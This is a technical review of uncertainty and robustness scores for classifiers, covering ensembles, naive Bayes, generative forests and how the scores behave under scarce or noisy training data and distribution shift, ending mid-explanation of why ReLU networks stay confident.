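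Total entropy can stay the same as training data shrink because its two parts can move in opposite directions. If the disagreement score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 bits while expected entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.3 bits, total entropy stays at 0.6 bits. A tester who records only the total would conclude that the ensemble does not respond to scarcity, even though its disagreement score has tripled.

Training length also affects the spread of dropout predictions. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to recognise eight findings on chest radiographs, using nested training sets of about 138 to 137,593 images. Every five epochs (passes through the training set), they ran each classifier 30 times with dropout on 34,860 validation images and recorded the standard deviation of its predictions.

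More training data lowered this standard deviation at every epoch checked, and the order of the training-set sizes was the same for all eight findings. But in every case the standard deviation also changed during training. It fell over the first 20 to 30 epochs, reached a minimum near the point of lowest validation loss, and rose again as the network overfitted. Two classifiers trained on the same number of images can therefore have different scores because they stopped training at different points.

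Hauke and colleagues did not fully separate the amount of data from the amount of training. All ten classifiers trained for 150 epochs in batches of 48 images, so the network received about 450 updates with the smallest training set and about 430,000 with the largest. Some of the extra spread at small sizes may come from networks that had hardly started to learn. A tester can check this by comparing the classifiers at equal numbers of epochs, at equal numbers of updates, and at the epoch where each has its lowest validation loss.

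### Why a deep ensemble responds only indirectly

A deep ensemble varies the random seed but not the sample of patients, and Jain and Bates separate the effects of the two. They create several resampled versions of the training set and train several networks with different seeds on each version. Let p(D, s) be the prediction of the network trained on version D with seed s, p̄(D) the average over seeds for one version, and p̄ the average over everything. The disagreement score of the whole collection is the sum of two parts:

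- Resampling part: H(p̄) minus the average of H(p̄(D)) over versions.
- Seed part: the average of H(p̄(D)) over versions, minus the average of H(p(D, s)) over all networks.

An ordinary deep ensemble estimates only something like the seed part. Jain and Bates confirmed this on four tasks, from CIFAR-10 to news articles. The deep ensemble's score was 83% to 94% of the seed part and ranked test cases similarly. The resampling part was 21% to 55% of the seed part, and this ratio was highest for photographs of skin lesions, the task with the fewest training images (900). That fits the idea that sampling matters more when data are scarce, but the tasks differed in many other ways and the study did not vary the size of any one dataset.

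Jiménez and colleagues found similar proportions in a regression problem, predicting how long New York taxi trips would take. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The predictions had a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seeds and 0.0033 from the choice of trips. A deep ensemble trained on a single set had a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of the total. Separate training sets give a better estimate than resampling because they contain new cases, but few developers have enough data for them.

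A deep ensemble's score can still rise as training data shrink, because the part of the score that comes from random seeds also depends on the amount of data. In artificial data that Jiménez and colleagues generated, variance from seeds and variance from sampling both fell as the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases. This finding qualifies Jain and Bates's suggestion that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would, since a larger ensemble makes the averaged prediction depend less on the seeds, but more data can reduce both kinds of variation.

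Each member of a bootstrap ensemble trains on its own resample of the data, but this did not close the gap on the taxi data, where the ensemble's variance was 0.0082, almost the same as the deep ensemble's. Resampling cannot add kinds of cases that the original sample lacks, and when data are very scarce it can produce identical members, as in the earlier example with two patients.

### Larger networks can disagree less

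Fellaji and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. They argue that a network with more units should have a higher disagreement score on the same data, because more functions are compatible with the data. In Bayesian linear regression with uncorrelated features, the epistemic variance is

k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²),

where k is the number of features, σ₀² is the prior variance of each coefficient and σ² is the noise variance. It rises with k and falls with n.

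The networks did the reverse. With the four standard methods, moving to a smaller network lowered the score in at most 17% of steps, and often in none. Fellaji and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect that the members represent the posterior poorly, since exact Bayesian inference would guarantee that the score falls on average as data are added. The guarantee for network size is weaker, because it compares a large model with a weighted average of all its smaller versions rather than with the particular small network a developer would otherwise train. Some of the drop in score at larger network sizes could also be legitimate, if the larger networks learned more from the same images.

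Whatever the cause, the level of the disagreement score is not comparable between networks of different sizes. If a developer switches to a larger network and the score falls, this does not show that the new network needs less data. A scarcity test should therefore keep the architecture fixed, and a threshold chosen for one network should not be reused for another.

### Conflictual ensembles

Fellaji and colleagues designed conflictual ensembles to make members disagree when there are few data. Each member slightly favours a class of its own. For ten classes there are ten members, and the member that favours class c minimises

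−Σ [log P(y | x) + λ log P(c | x)]

over the training cases, where y is the true class of input x. They set λ to 0.05, which has the same effect as adding one invented case of class c for every twenty real ones. Label smoothing also adds invented labels, but it spreads them evenly over all classes, so it pulls the members towards the same prediction instead of different ones.

This works for the level of the score, which fell in at least 97% of the steps to larger training sets. The score also rose in at least 96% of the steps to larger networks, although Fellaji and colleagues had not designed the method to have this effect. Accuracy was slightly higher than with an ordinary deep ensemble.

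However, the conflictual ensemble was no better than an ordinary deep ensemble at detecting errors. Averaged over all dataset and network sizes, the ordinary ensemble's disagreement score had an error-detection AUROC of 0.934 on MNIST, 0.826 on SVHN and 0.748 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.932, 0.782 and 0.741 for the conflictual ensemble.

One possible reason is that the loss adds invented cases in proportion to the real ones, so their influence never fades. Suppose that the training data are unlimited and an image is certain to be a 3. A flexible member that favours 3 predicts it with probability 1, but each of the other nine predicts it with probability 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and gives the rest to the class it favours. The disagreement score therefore stays at 0.14 bits. For an image that is equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes, the score is only 0.01 bits. In this limit, the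 score is higher for the clear image than for the ambiguous one, although errors occur on the ambiguous one. Adding a fixed number of invented cases would avoid the problem, since their influence would shrink as real data accumulated.

### Errors that all members share

Disagreement also stays low when every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues base their case against current epistemic scores on a standard decomposition. For squared error, the expected loss at a given input is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias of the average prediction, and the variance of individual predictions around that average. The noise is aleatoric, and they count the other two terms as epistemic. Methods that measure disagreement can estimate only the variance of the predictions.

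In regression, bias missing from the epistemic estimate can be counted as aleatoric uncertainty instead. Networks commonly predict both a mean and a variance, and training pushes the predicted variance towards the average squared distance between outcomes and the predicted mean. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.3, the network learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10. If all ensemble members make this same error, the aleatoric estimate is ten times too high and the epistemic estimate is zero.

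Small training sets make shared mistakes more likely because developers rely more on regularisation, techniques that keep a network from fitting chance patterns. Regularisation makes the ensemble members' predictions smoother and more alike. It reduces variance but increases bias, so it can lower the disagreement score while the model remains wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues tested how much the omission matters on their artificial data. They compared a deep ensemble with 200 reference networks, trained with ten seeds on each of 20 fresh datasets. The table gives the square of their average bias, which is on the same scale as the variances.

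| | 100 training cases | 500 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble: epistemic estimate | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Deep ensemble: squared average bias | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Reference networks: variance | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Reference networks: squared average bias | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The ensemble's squared bias was about three times its epistemic estimate, so the estimate left out a large part of the error. Results from the reference networks suggest that it missed even more variance. The variance of those networks was about six times their squared bias, and the deep ensemble captured only 17% of that variance with 100 cases and 31% with 500. These averages understate bias somewhat, because squaring an average gives less weight to the places where bias is large, and here it was largest where the curve was hard to learn.

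The ensemble's estimate also rose too little as the training data shrank. Cutting the training set from 500 cases to 100 roughly tripled the variance of the reference networks but did not quite double the ensemble's estimate. Even that increase is uncertain, because the estimate varied more between runs than between the two training set sizes.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but their results include exceptions. With 100 cases, a network using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the Bayesian posterior, had an average epistemic variance of 2.1, about 50 times that of the reference networks, and the Laplace approximation gave 4.2. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to the methods failing to learn the curve. The recommendation is reasonable for deep ensembles, but a high score from another method may indicate little about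 how much the network could learn from more data.

Held-out cases can reveal the bias that the members share. Jiménez and colleagues discuss one method that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on cases the first was not trained on. This captures bias but requires more labelled data, which is a serious drawback when only fifty cases are available.

### Whether label noise also raises the disagreement score

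A score that rises when training data are scarce could also rise when the task is harder for any other reason. To test this, researchers can make the labels noisier while keeping the training set the same size. If the disagreement score rises as much as it does when the training set shrinks, a high score does not show that data are scarce.

De Jong and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels at random, in steps of 10 percentage points, and again correlated each score with the error rate. Expected entropy rose in every combination of dataset and method, usually with a correlation above 0.9. The disagreement score should have had a correlation near zero, but its results were mixed.

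| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Wine (tabular) | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.87 | 0.95 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Contamination was worst on the two small datasets, possibly because networks trained on few examples can memorise the false labels and then make different predictions for inputs between those examples. With plenty of data, the false labels among similar cases may largely cancel out. A deep ensemble trained from scratch on the much larger ImageNet fits this explanation, since the correlation between its disagreement score and label noise was only 0.015. However, that figure comes from a single run at four noise levels, and the correlation could also be near zero if the score rose and then fell as noise increased.

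The formula used to compute the score matters too. De Jong and colleagues also tested a method in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class's raw output, before converting the outputs into probabilities. Its epistemic score rose with label noise in every case, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.997, so it could not distinguish noise from scarcity. For the three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, even the standard entropy-based disagreement score had a correlation above 0.9 with label noise.

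Wimmer and colleagues added noise differently, by reducing the images' resolution. Expected entropy rose, while most models' disagreement scores stayed low and almost constant, even when images were reduced to 3 × 3 pixels and accuracy had fallen sharply. De Jong and colleagues would count a constant score as success, but Wimmer and colleagues had expected some increase, because noisier data also make the boundary between classes harder to learn.

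Some increase is also legitimate, because noise in the training labels is enough by itself to add epistemic uncertainty. The reverse check therefore tests what a high score means, not whether it is correct. If scarcity and label noise both raise the score, a developer needs other evidence before paying for more cases.

### How to read a flat or falling curve

If an uncertainty score stays flat as the training set shrinks, the score may be failing to detect the shortage of data, or the shortage may be too mild to affect accuracy much. De Jong and colleagues advise checking that accuracy changes substantially over the chosen dataset sizes and, if it does not, using smaller ones. For example, a drop from 90% accuracy with 200 cases to 89% with 50 is too small to show whether the score works.

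If accuracy does fall as the training set shrinks, plotting the disagreement score and expected entropy separately narrows down the cause.

| As training data shrink and errors increase | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement is flat, expected entropy rises | Underfitting, or a bias that all members share | Train longer on the small sets, or try a more flexible model |
| Disagreement is flat, expected entropy is flat or falls | Confident members that are too similar | Vary the training cases and starting weights, and weaken any label smoothing |
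| Disagreement rises, total entropy is flat | Overfitted members whose confidence offsets their disagreement | Use the disagreement score, or stop training earlier |
| Disagreement rises, then falls at the smallest sizes | Too little data to make the members differ | Add a prior that creates differences, such as random prior functions |

The causes can occur together, so the table is only a starting point for diagnosis. A more direct check is to train networks on separate samples of the same size. To learn how a model trained on 100 cases behaves, a developer with 1,000 labelled cases can split them into ten samples of 100 and train a model on each. If the ten models disagree much more than the members of an ensemble trained on any one sample, the ensemble is missing variation caused by scarce data. If the ten models agree but are often wrong on held-out cases, the remaining possible causes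 are bias and noise, and a more flexible model may show which is responsible.

The size of a rise matters as well as its direction. A tester can choose a threshold on the model trained with the most data, apply it unchanged to the models trained with less, and record the share of each model's errors that score above it. If the error rate doubles and that share falls, more than twice as many errors score below the threshold, even if the average score has risen at every step.

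## Entropy and robustness scores on small, noisy tabular data

Robustness scores measure how far a classifier's learned distribution can change before its prediction changes. Unlike standard uncertainty scores, they are not meant to estimate how much error that distribution contains. Detavernier and De Bock compared the two on tabular data in four papers from 2025 and 2026.

### How a robustness score works

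The method was designed for generative classifiers, which learn a joint distribution P(c, f) over classes and features and predict the class with the highest joint probability for the record f. Detavernier and De Bock surround this distribution with a neighbourhood of alternatives, called an ε-contamination. It contains every mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be any distribution over classes and features. At ε = 0 the neighbourhood contains only P, and it grows with ε. The robustness score is the smallest ε at which some distribution in the neighbourhood stops predicting the original class.

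When the contamination applies to the whole joint distribution, the result is the global score, which has a simple formula. Let c₁ be the predicted class and c₂ its closest rival. The most damaging Q puts all its probability on the record f combined with class c₂. The joint probability of c₂ is then (1 − ε)P(c₂, f) + ε, and that of c₁ is (1 − ε)P(c₁, f). The two are equal when ε/(1 − ε) = Δ, where Δ = P(c₁, f) − P(c₂, f), so

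global score = Δ/(1 + Δ).

Δ is the margin between the two classes multiplied by P(f), the probability of the record itself. The global score is therefore higher for common records as well as for those with a wide margin. With many features, P(f) can vary so much that it affects the score more than the margin does. For example, a record with a margin of 0.99 gets a lower score than one with a margin of 0.01 if it is a thousand times rarer.

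The local score contaminates the parts of the model instead. For naive Bayes, these are the class probabilities P(c) and the feature probabilities P(fᵢ | c), each of which can change by the same ε. Every distribution in the neighbourhood is then itself a naive Bayes classifier. With t = ε/(1 − ε), the local score is the ε that solves

max over c ≠ c₁ of (P(c) + t) · (P(f₁ | c) + t) · … · (P(f_N | c) + t) = P(c₁, f),

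where N is the number of features. The left side rises steadily with t, so there is exactly one solution. Bisection finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Neither score can exceed 0.5, and neither requires an ensemble.

An invented example shows what robustness scores can add to entropy. Half of all patients are ill, and only one feature is recorded for each patient. One patient has a common value of this feature and another has a rare value, but both values are nine times as frequent among the ill as among the healthy.

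| | Common value | Rare value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among the ill | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Frequency among the healthy | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Predicted probability of illness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Global robustness | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| Local robustness | 0.286 | 0.008 |

If the training set has 100 ill patients, a frequency of 0.009 is about one person. A different sample could easily have reversed the second prediction but not the first. Entropy is the same for both predictions, but the robustness scores are far lower for the second.

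Robustness scores depend on how rare a value is within the training set, not on the size of the set. Duplicating every case leaves the observed frequencies and the robustness scores unchanged, apart from any effect of smoothing. A classifier trained on 50 patients can therefore have the same robustness scores as one trained on 5,000. The scores may still rank predictions well, but there is no reason to expect their average level to indicate scarce data.

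### Robustness in the reversed-order example

If the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of the model's distribution that is smaller than the robustness score, the classifier is guaranteed to predict the same class as someone who knows the true distribution. The prediction can still be wrong by chance, but no better prediction is possible from the same features. Checking whether the true distribution is that close requires labelled test cases.

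In the earlier naive Bayes example, the true distribution is not close, and feature noise causes entropy-based rejection to discard the better prediction first. With β = 0.2, the classifier is right 39% of the time when no weak feature matches the strong one and 96% of the time when one does.

In the case with no matches, the predicted class B has a joint probability of 0.0324. The equation for the local score is

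(0.5 + t)(0.794 + t)(0.32 + t)³ = 0.0324.

The left side is 0.0235 at t = 0.05, which is too low, and 0.0397 at t = 0.10, which is too high. At the midpoint, 0.075, it is 0.0308. Halving the interval further gives t ≈ 0.080, and the local score is 0.080/1.080 = 0.074. The same calculation for one match gives 0.047.

The local score therefore also ranks the worse prediction as more reliable. It orders all four groups of cases as entropy does, so the two scores have identical accuracy-rejection curves here. The global score has the same fault, at 0.019 for no matches and 0.012 for one. At lower noise levels, the local score does slightly worse than entropy because it reverses the two groups once β exceeds about 0.085, whereas entropy does so at about 0.105.

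The guarantee does not apply because the noise moved the distribution too far. In a neighbourhood of size ε, every probability is at least 1 − ε times its learned value. The noise raised the probability that the strong feature points to the wrong class from 0.01 to 0.206. For the neighbourhood to include the original 0.01, ε would have to be at least 1 − 0.01/0.206 = 0.95, but no robustness score can exceed 0.5. Robustness scores therefore offer no general protection against feature noise, and experiments are needed to show whether they help in practice.

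### The first test, on artificial data

In 2025, Detavernier and De Bock first compared the scores on artificial data with three classes and four features, which have two, three, three and four possible values. In 70% of the test distribution, the features are independent within each class, and each class strongly favours one value of each feature. The other 30% is random, which breaks naive Bayes's independence assumption and makes the task harder.

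They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases at each of the three shift levels described earlier. For each combination of training set size and shift level, they averaged the results of all 100 training sets. They used the same 1,000 test cases throughout and compared the two robustness scores with all the standard uncertainty scores except the margin.

As the training sets shrank, the accuracy curves for the uncertainty scores fell, while those for the robustness scores stayed relatively high. This gap grew as the distribution shift increased, especially for small training sets. The robustness curves dropped considerably only with 25 cases and the largest shift. They also varied less across training sets than the uncertainty curves did. With 100 cases and no shift, the two kinds of score performed comparably.

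The paper presents these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The design may also favour robustness scores, because the training distribution is a mixture of the test distribution and a random one. This resembles the contamination that the scores assume, except that here the training distribution is the contaminated one.

On the artificial data, the global score did best when data were both scarce and shifted. It did much worse on real data, perhaps because the artificial data have only 72 possible records. With 20 or more features, the probability of a record varies far more and can dominate the score.

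### Fourteen real datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock repeated the comparison on 14 public datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for testing classifiers. The tasks include predicting income, credit approval, heart disease and whether a student will pass. They trained naive Bayes on the full, unaltered training set in the normal condition, and on 50 cases with β = 0.2 in the hardest condition of the grid described earlier.

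Local robustness had the highest AU-ARC of the eight scores on 6 of the 14 datasets in the normal condition and on 9 in the hardest one. These counts don't show how large the differences are. The following are the paper's figures averaged over the 14 datasets.

| Score | Mean AU-ARC, normal | Mean AU-ARC, 50 cases and β = 0.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model entropy | 0.893 | 0.830 | −0.063 |
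| Total entropy | 0.896 | 0.834 | −0.062 |
| Disagreement score | 0.880 | 0.827 | −0.054 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 | −0.032 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 | −0.044 |

Entropy performed slightly better than local robustness in the normal condition and slightly worse in the hardest one. The difference of 0.012 in the hardest condition means that a user who rejects predictions by local robustness would accept about 1.2 fewer errors per 100 accepted predictions than one who uses entropy, averaged over all rejection rates. This gain is modest, and entropy remains useful even in that condition.

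Part of each fall reflects lower accuracy, which can also widen an existing gap between two scores. Lower accuracy would not normally reverse the gap, so the change of order between entropy and local robustness is better evidence than the size of either fall that noise and scarcity harm entropy more than they harm local robustness.

The disagreement score did no better than entropy in the hardest condition, although it is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. This may be because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 50 corrupted cases, so the ensemble members can agree on false patterns created by the noise.

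The averages hide large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Entropy, normal | Local robustness, normal | Entropy, hardest | Total entropy, hardest | Local robustness, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7 | 0.919 | 0.889 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.850 |
| SPECT Heart | 22 | 0.946 | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.913 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 8 | 0.923 | 0.882 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.861 |
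| Nursery | 8 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.782 | 0.758 | 0.794 |
| Student Performance (Portuguese) | 29 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.898 |

On Adult and SPECT Heart, both kinds of entropy beat local robustness even with 50 noisy cases. The global robustness score failed badly on SPECT Heart, a heart-scan dataset, where its AU-ARC in the normal condition was 0.574, compared with 0.946 for entropy. Australian Credit Approval follows the expected pattern most clearly, with entropy ahead by 0.041 in the normal condition and behind by the same amount in the hardest one.

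On the National Poll on Healthy Aging, no score had an AU-ARC above 0.52 in either condition. If the features contain little information about the class, even the predictions that look safest will often be wrong.

The paper reports the full grid of training-set sizes and noise levels only for the Portuguese student data, as curves. On that data, the gap between robustness and uncertainty scores widened as the training set shrank and as noise increased, with noise having the clearer effect. For the other 13 datasets, the paper reports only the normal and hardest conditions, so those results don't separate the effect of scarcity from that of noise.

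### How certain the advantage is

Detavernier and De Bock report no significance tests or confidence intervals, but treating the 14 datasets as a random sample of tasks allows a rough check. In the hardest condition, local robustness had a higher AU-ARC than single-model entropy on 12 datasets, and the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about 0.002 to 0.022. It had a higher AU-ARC than total entropy on 10 datasets, but that interval includes zero, running from about −0.005 to 0.021. Both intervals are probably too narrow because some of the datasets are related, with two about solar flares and two about students.

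The results for the normal condition are even less certain. The earlier paper *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) tested naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets and found no clear winner. On four datasets, the ranking of entropy and local robustness reversed between that paper and the one from March 2026. On the heart disease data, the AU-ARC for entropy was 0.760 in the first paper and 0.871 in the second. The most likely cause is a different random split, since a 40% test set from 297 patients contains only about 119 patients.

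On two datasets, Breast Cancer Wisconsin and the smaller solar flare data, entropy had a higher AU-ARC in the hardest condition than in the normal one. This is probably also due to chance, because fewer and noisier training cases should not make a classifier's predictions better or easier to rank.

Another sign of imprecision is that entropy, the top probability and the margin gave different results on the Portuguese student data, where they should have matched because there are only two classes. Their AU-ARCs in the hardest condition were 0.862, 0.857 and 0.854. The differences probably come from rounding or from the order of tied cases, because naive Bayes with 29 features can produce probabilities so close to 1 that a computer cannot distinguish them. The spread of 0.008 is not much smaller than the average advantage of local robustness over entropy.

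The datasets also contain no continuous features or missing values, so they do not represent the many hospital tables that consist mainly of continuous measurements with some values missing.

### Generative forests

Results for generative forests show that the choice of classifier can affect entropy more than noise does. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case's features until the case reaches a leaf, then predicts the most common class among the training cases in that leaf. An ordinary tree estimates only P(c | f), which is not enough to compute the robustness scores described so far.

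*Joints in Random Forests*, by Correia, Peharz and de Campos, shows how to turn such a tree into a joint distribution. Each branch is weighted by the share of training cases reaching its split that take it, and each leaf gets its own distribution over features and classes. In the paper's example, the first split sends 20 of 100 training cases one way and 80 the other. A second split divides the 80 equally, and one of its leaves contains 10 cases of class 0 and 30 of class 1. The joint probability of reaching this leaf and having class 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. Multiplying this by the frequencies of a particular record's feature values in the leaf gives the probability of that record.

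A generative forest combines many such trees. The Ghent experiments use a version that averages the trees' joint distributions into a single P(c, f).

*Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) introduced the local robustness score for these forests. The method contaminates the branch weights. At each question, the most damaging change moves a share ε of the weight from the branch that favours the predicted class more to the other branch. For a given ε, the method works from the leaves up to the root to find the smallest possible lead of the predicted class over each rival. The score is the ε at which the lead disappears, found by binary search.

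Correia and colleagues found that more robust predictions were more often right on 12 datasets, but they did not compare the robustness score with entropy. They warn that a prediction for a very unusual input, such as a misshapen handwritten digit, can be robust but should not be trusted, because the model has seen nothing similar. They suggest checking P(f) as well as robustness.

In the normal condition of the March 2026 test, Detavernier and De Bock's figures for generative forests, averaged over the 14 datasets, give an AU-ARC of 0.847 with single-model entropy, 0.879 with total entropy, 0.886 with the disagreement score and 0.896 with local robustness. Local robustness scored 0.049 higher than single-model entropy, about four times the gap for naive Bayes in the hardest condition, even though no training data had been removed or corrupted. On the mathematics version of the student data,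 single-model entropy reached 0.777 and local robustness 0.962. The paper has no table for generative forests trained on small, noisy samples, so it is unknown whether those conditions would widen the gap.

In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock retested 11 of the 14 datasets, with ten random splits each and no added noise. The table gives the mean accuracy of generative forests on the predictions that remain after rejection.

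| Share rejected | Single-model entropy | Total entropy | Disagreement score | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| 90% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 91.7% | 90.2% |

As more of the predictions with the highest single-model entropy were rejected, accuracy on the rest rose at first and then fell. The error rate was 16.2% after rejecting the most uncertain tenth, but 18.6% among the tenth with the lowest entropy. A hospital that automated only the diagnoses with the lowest entropy would therefore have a higher error rate on automated diagnoses than one that automated nearly all of them. The tenth of predictions with the lowest disagreement score had an error rate of 8.3%.

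The figures at 90% rejection are based on few predictions. The smallest of the 11 datasets has 323 cases, so a test set contains about 129, of which about 13 remain. But the drop in accuracy with entropy appears in the mean over all 11 datasets and ten splits, and accuracy was already lower at 75% rejection than at 25%.

The way the forest combines its trees is a likely cause. Correia and colleagues grow each tree until every leaf contains cases of only one class. If the Ghent forests are grown the same way, each tree assigns a probability of 1 to a single class. The forest then weights each tree's vote by the probability the tree gives to the record, and these probabilities can differ enormously between trees.

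Suppose 24 of 25 trees predict illness, each giving the record a probability of 0.00001, and the last tree predicts health and gives it 0.01. The forest predicts health with a probability of 0.01/0.01024, or 98%. Ten features whose frequencies each differ by a factor of two are enough to produce this thousandfold difference between trees. The entropy is only 0.16 bits, even though 24 trees disagree with the prediction. The disagreement score can reveal this conflict, because forests trained on other bootstrap samples will often have a different dominant tree.

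Naive Bayes did not have this problem in the same experiment. At 90% rejection, its accuracy was 91.9% with entropy, 92.5% with the disagreement score and 92.6% with local robustness. So the poor result applies to entropy computed from forests, not to entropy in general.

### Other neighbourhoods

The September paper also replaces ε-contamination with two other ways of changing probabilities. In a total variation neighbourhood of size δ, a model's estimated probability q can move up or down by up to δ. In a chi-squared neighbourhood, it can move by up to √(δq(1 − q)). Both keep the probability between 0 and 1. The chi-squared rule has a natural link to scarce data because, with δ = 1/n, the largest permitted change equals the standard error of a frequency observed in n cases.

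The chi-squared version did best for naive Bayes, with a mean AU-ARC of 0.884, compared with 0.882 for total entropy and 0.878 for single-model entropy. For generative forests, the total variation version did best, with 0.880, compared with 0.877 for the disagreement score and 0.841 for single-model entropy. Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best score, because many differences are small and the ranking depends on the classifier and the rejection rate.

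The new neighbourhoods don't fix the reversed-order example. The total variation scores are 0.038 for the case with no matches and 0.025 for the case with one, so the less accurate prediction still looks more robust. The chi-squared scores are also in the wrong order.

All the robustness scores have the practical advantage of needing only the original classifier. A hospital that buys a finished model, for example, may not have the training data to build an ensemble. It would still need access to the model's internal probabilities to compute a local robustness score.

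### Combining uncertainty and robustness

Since uncertainty and robustness scores miss different errors, a combination might find more of them than either alone. The two scores have different scales, so Detavernier and De Bock combine the orders in which they would reject predictions. If a prediction is in place n_u by uncertainty and n_r by robustness, its position in the hybrid ordering depends on

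w · n_u + (1 − w) · n_r.

The weight w is the value between 0 and 1 that gives the highest AU-ARC on the training set. A weight of 1 uses only uncertainty, and a weight of 0 uses only robustness.

On the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, the AU-ARC was 0.9968 with entropy, 0.9961 with global robustness and 0.9978 with the hybrid ordering, which weighted the two about equally. At a rejection rate of 10%, the hybrid raised accuracy by more than one percentage point over entropy and removed more than half of the remaining errors. The AU-ARC hardly changed because entropy and the hybrid were equally good at higher rejection rates.

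The March 2026 version adds a correction for overfitting that shifts w towards 0 or 1 by an amount chosen by cross-validation. For naive Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock combined expected entropy with local robustness in a hybrid score. The mean AU-ARC over the 14 datasets, again calculated from their tables, was 0.894 for expected entropy, 0.887 for local robustness and 0.898 for the hybrid. Total entropy, which doesn't use a robustness score, reached 0.896, only about 0.002 below the hybrid.

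For generative forests, the hybrid of total entropy and local robustness had a mean of 0.897, compared with 0.896 for local robustness alone. In 12 of the 14 cases, the procedure set the weight w to exactly 0 or 1, thus using only one of the scores. This may be because deep trees make few mistakes on their training data, which leaves few errors for learning a good weight.

All these hybrid results come from the normal condition. Learning the weight could be harder with only 50 noisy training cases, because the training set would contain few errors to learn from and the weight that works best on corrupted records may not be best for clean ones.

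### Robustness without a joint distribution

Most classifiers in common use are discriminative, which means that they estimate P(c | f) but not P(f). Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, derive a robustness score for them from a neighbourhood that limits how much the odds between any two events can change. Its formula is

(p₁ − p₂)/p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. The score works with continuous features and takes almost no computation.

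With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the new score becomes 2 − 1/p₁. This rises with p₁, so the score ranks predictions exactly as entropy and the top probability do, and it cannot find errors that entropy misses. Any advantage of the older robustness scores on two-class problems must come from information that P(c | f) leaves out, such as how rare a patient's feature values are.

With more classes, the rankings can differ. A top probability of 0.30 with a runner-up of 0.10 gives a score of 0.67, while 0.60 with a runner-up of 0.35 gives only 0.42. The second prediction could still have lower entropy, because the first spreads 60% of its probability over the remaining classes.

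Lassance and De Bock tested their score on 15 datasets, most of them with mainly continuous features. For generative forests, they report that their score ranked predictions better than the local robustness score, which did poorly on a dataset about students. The reason is unclear, since local scores had done well in the earlier experiments with discrete features. Lassance and De Bock did not compare their score with entropy.

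They also corrupted 5% to 20% of the training and validation labels, then used the score to choose between two classifiers for each case and measured the accuracy of the chosen predictions. The better of their two methods beat the single best classifier on 11 or 12 of the 15 datasets at each level of corruption. This is evidence that the score can help select a model under label noise, but they did not test whether low scores flag errors in this experiment.

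Lassance and De Bock warn that their score, like many uncertainty scores, can favour overconfident predictions, and they recommend calibrating the classifier first. But with two classes, a correction such as temperature scaling would not change the ranking of predictions.

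## Neural networks and regression models under distribution shift

A neural network that is well calibrated on familiar data can become overconfident when its inputs change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was the first large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods for classifiers under such shifts. It measured the accuracy and calibration of classifiers on increasingly corrupted data. Traditional methods that use held-out data to adjust a trained network's probabilities fell short, as did several other methods. Deep ensembles did well, and researchers have used them as a strong baseline since.

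Temperature scaling, the usual correction for miscalibrated probabilities, can fail under distribution shift because it divides a network's log-odds by a constant fitted to familiar data. Suppose a two-class network gives log-odds of 4 (a probability of 0.98) to predictions that are right 88% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by 2 gives the correct probability of 0.88. If only 70% of the predictions with log-odds of 4 are right on blurred images, the divisor would have to be 4.7, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

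An ensemble's confidence can fall under distribution shift without recalibration. If five networks each give one of two classes a probability of 95%, and blur makes two of them switch to the other class with the same confidence, the average probability of the first class drops from 95% to 59%. Averaging helps only if the networks react differently to the blur.

### Why ReLU classifiers stay confident far from the data

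In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) explain why many networks remain confident about inputs that are nothing like their training data. Their five-step argument concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

1. A ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, with an output that changes linearly with its inputs. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is therefore a linear function (plus a constant).
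2. The units divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, with one linear function in each.
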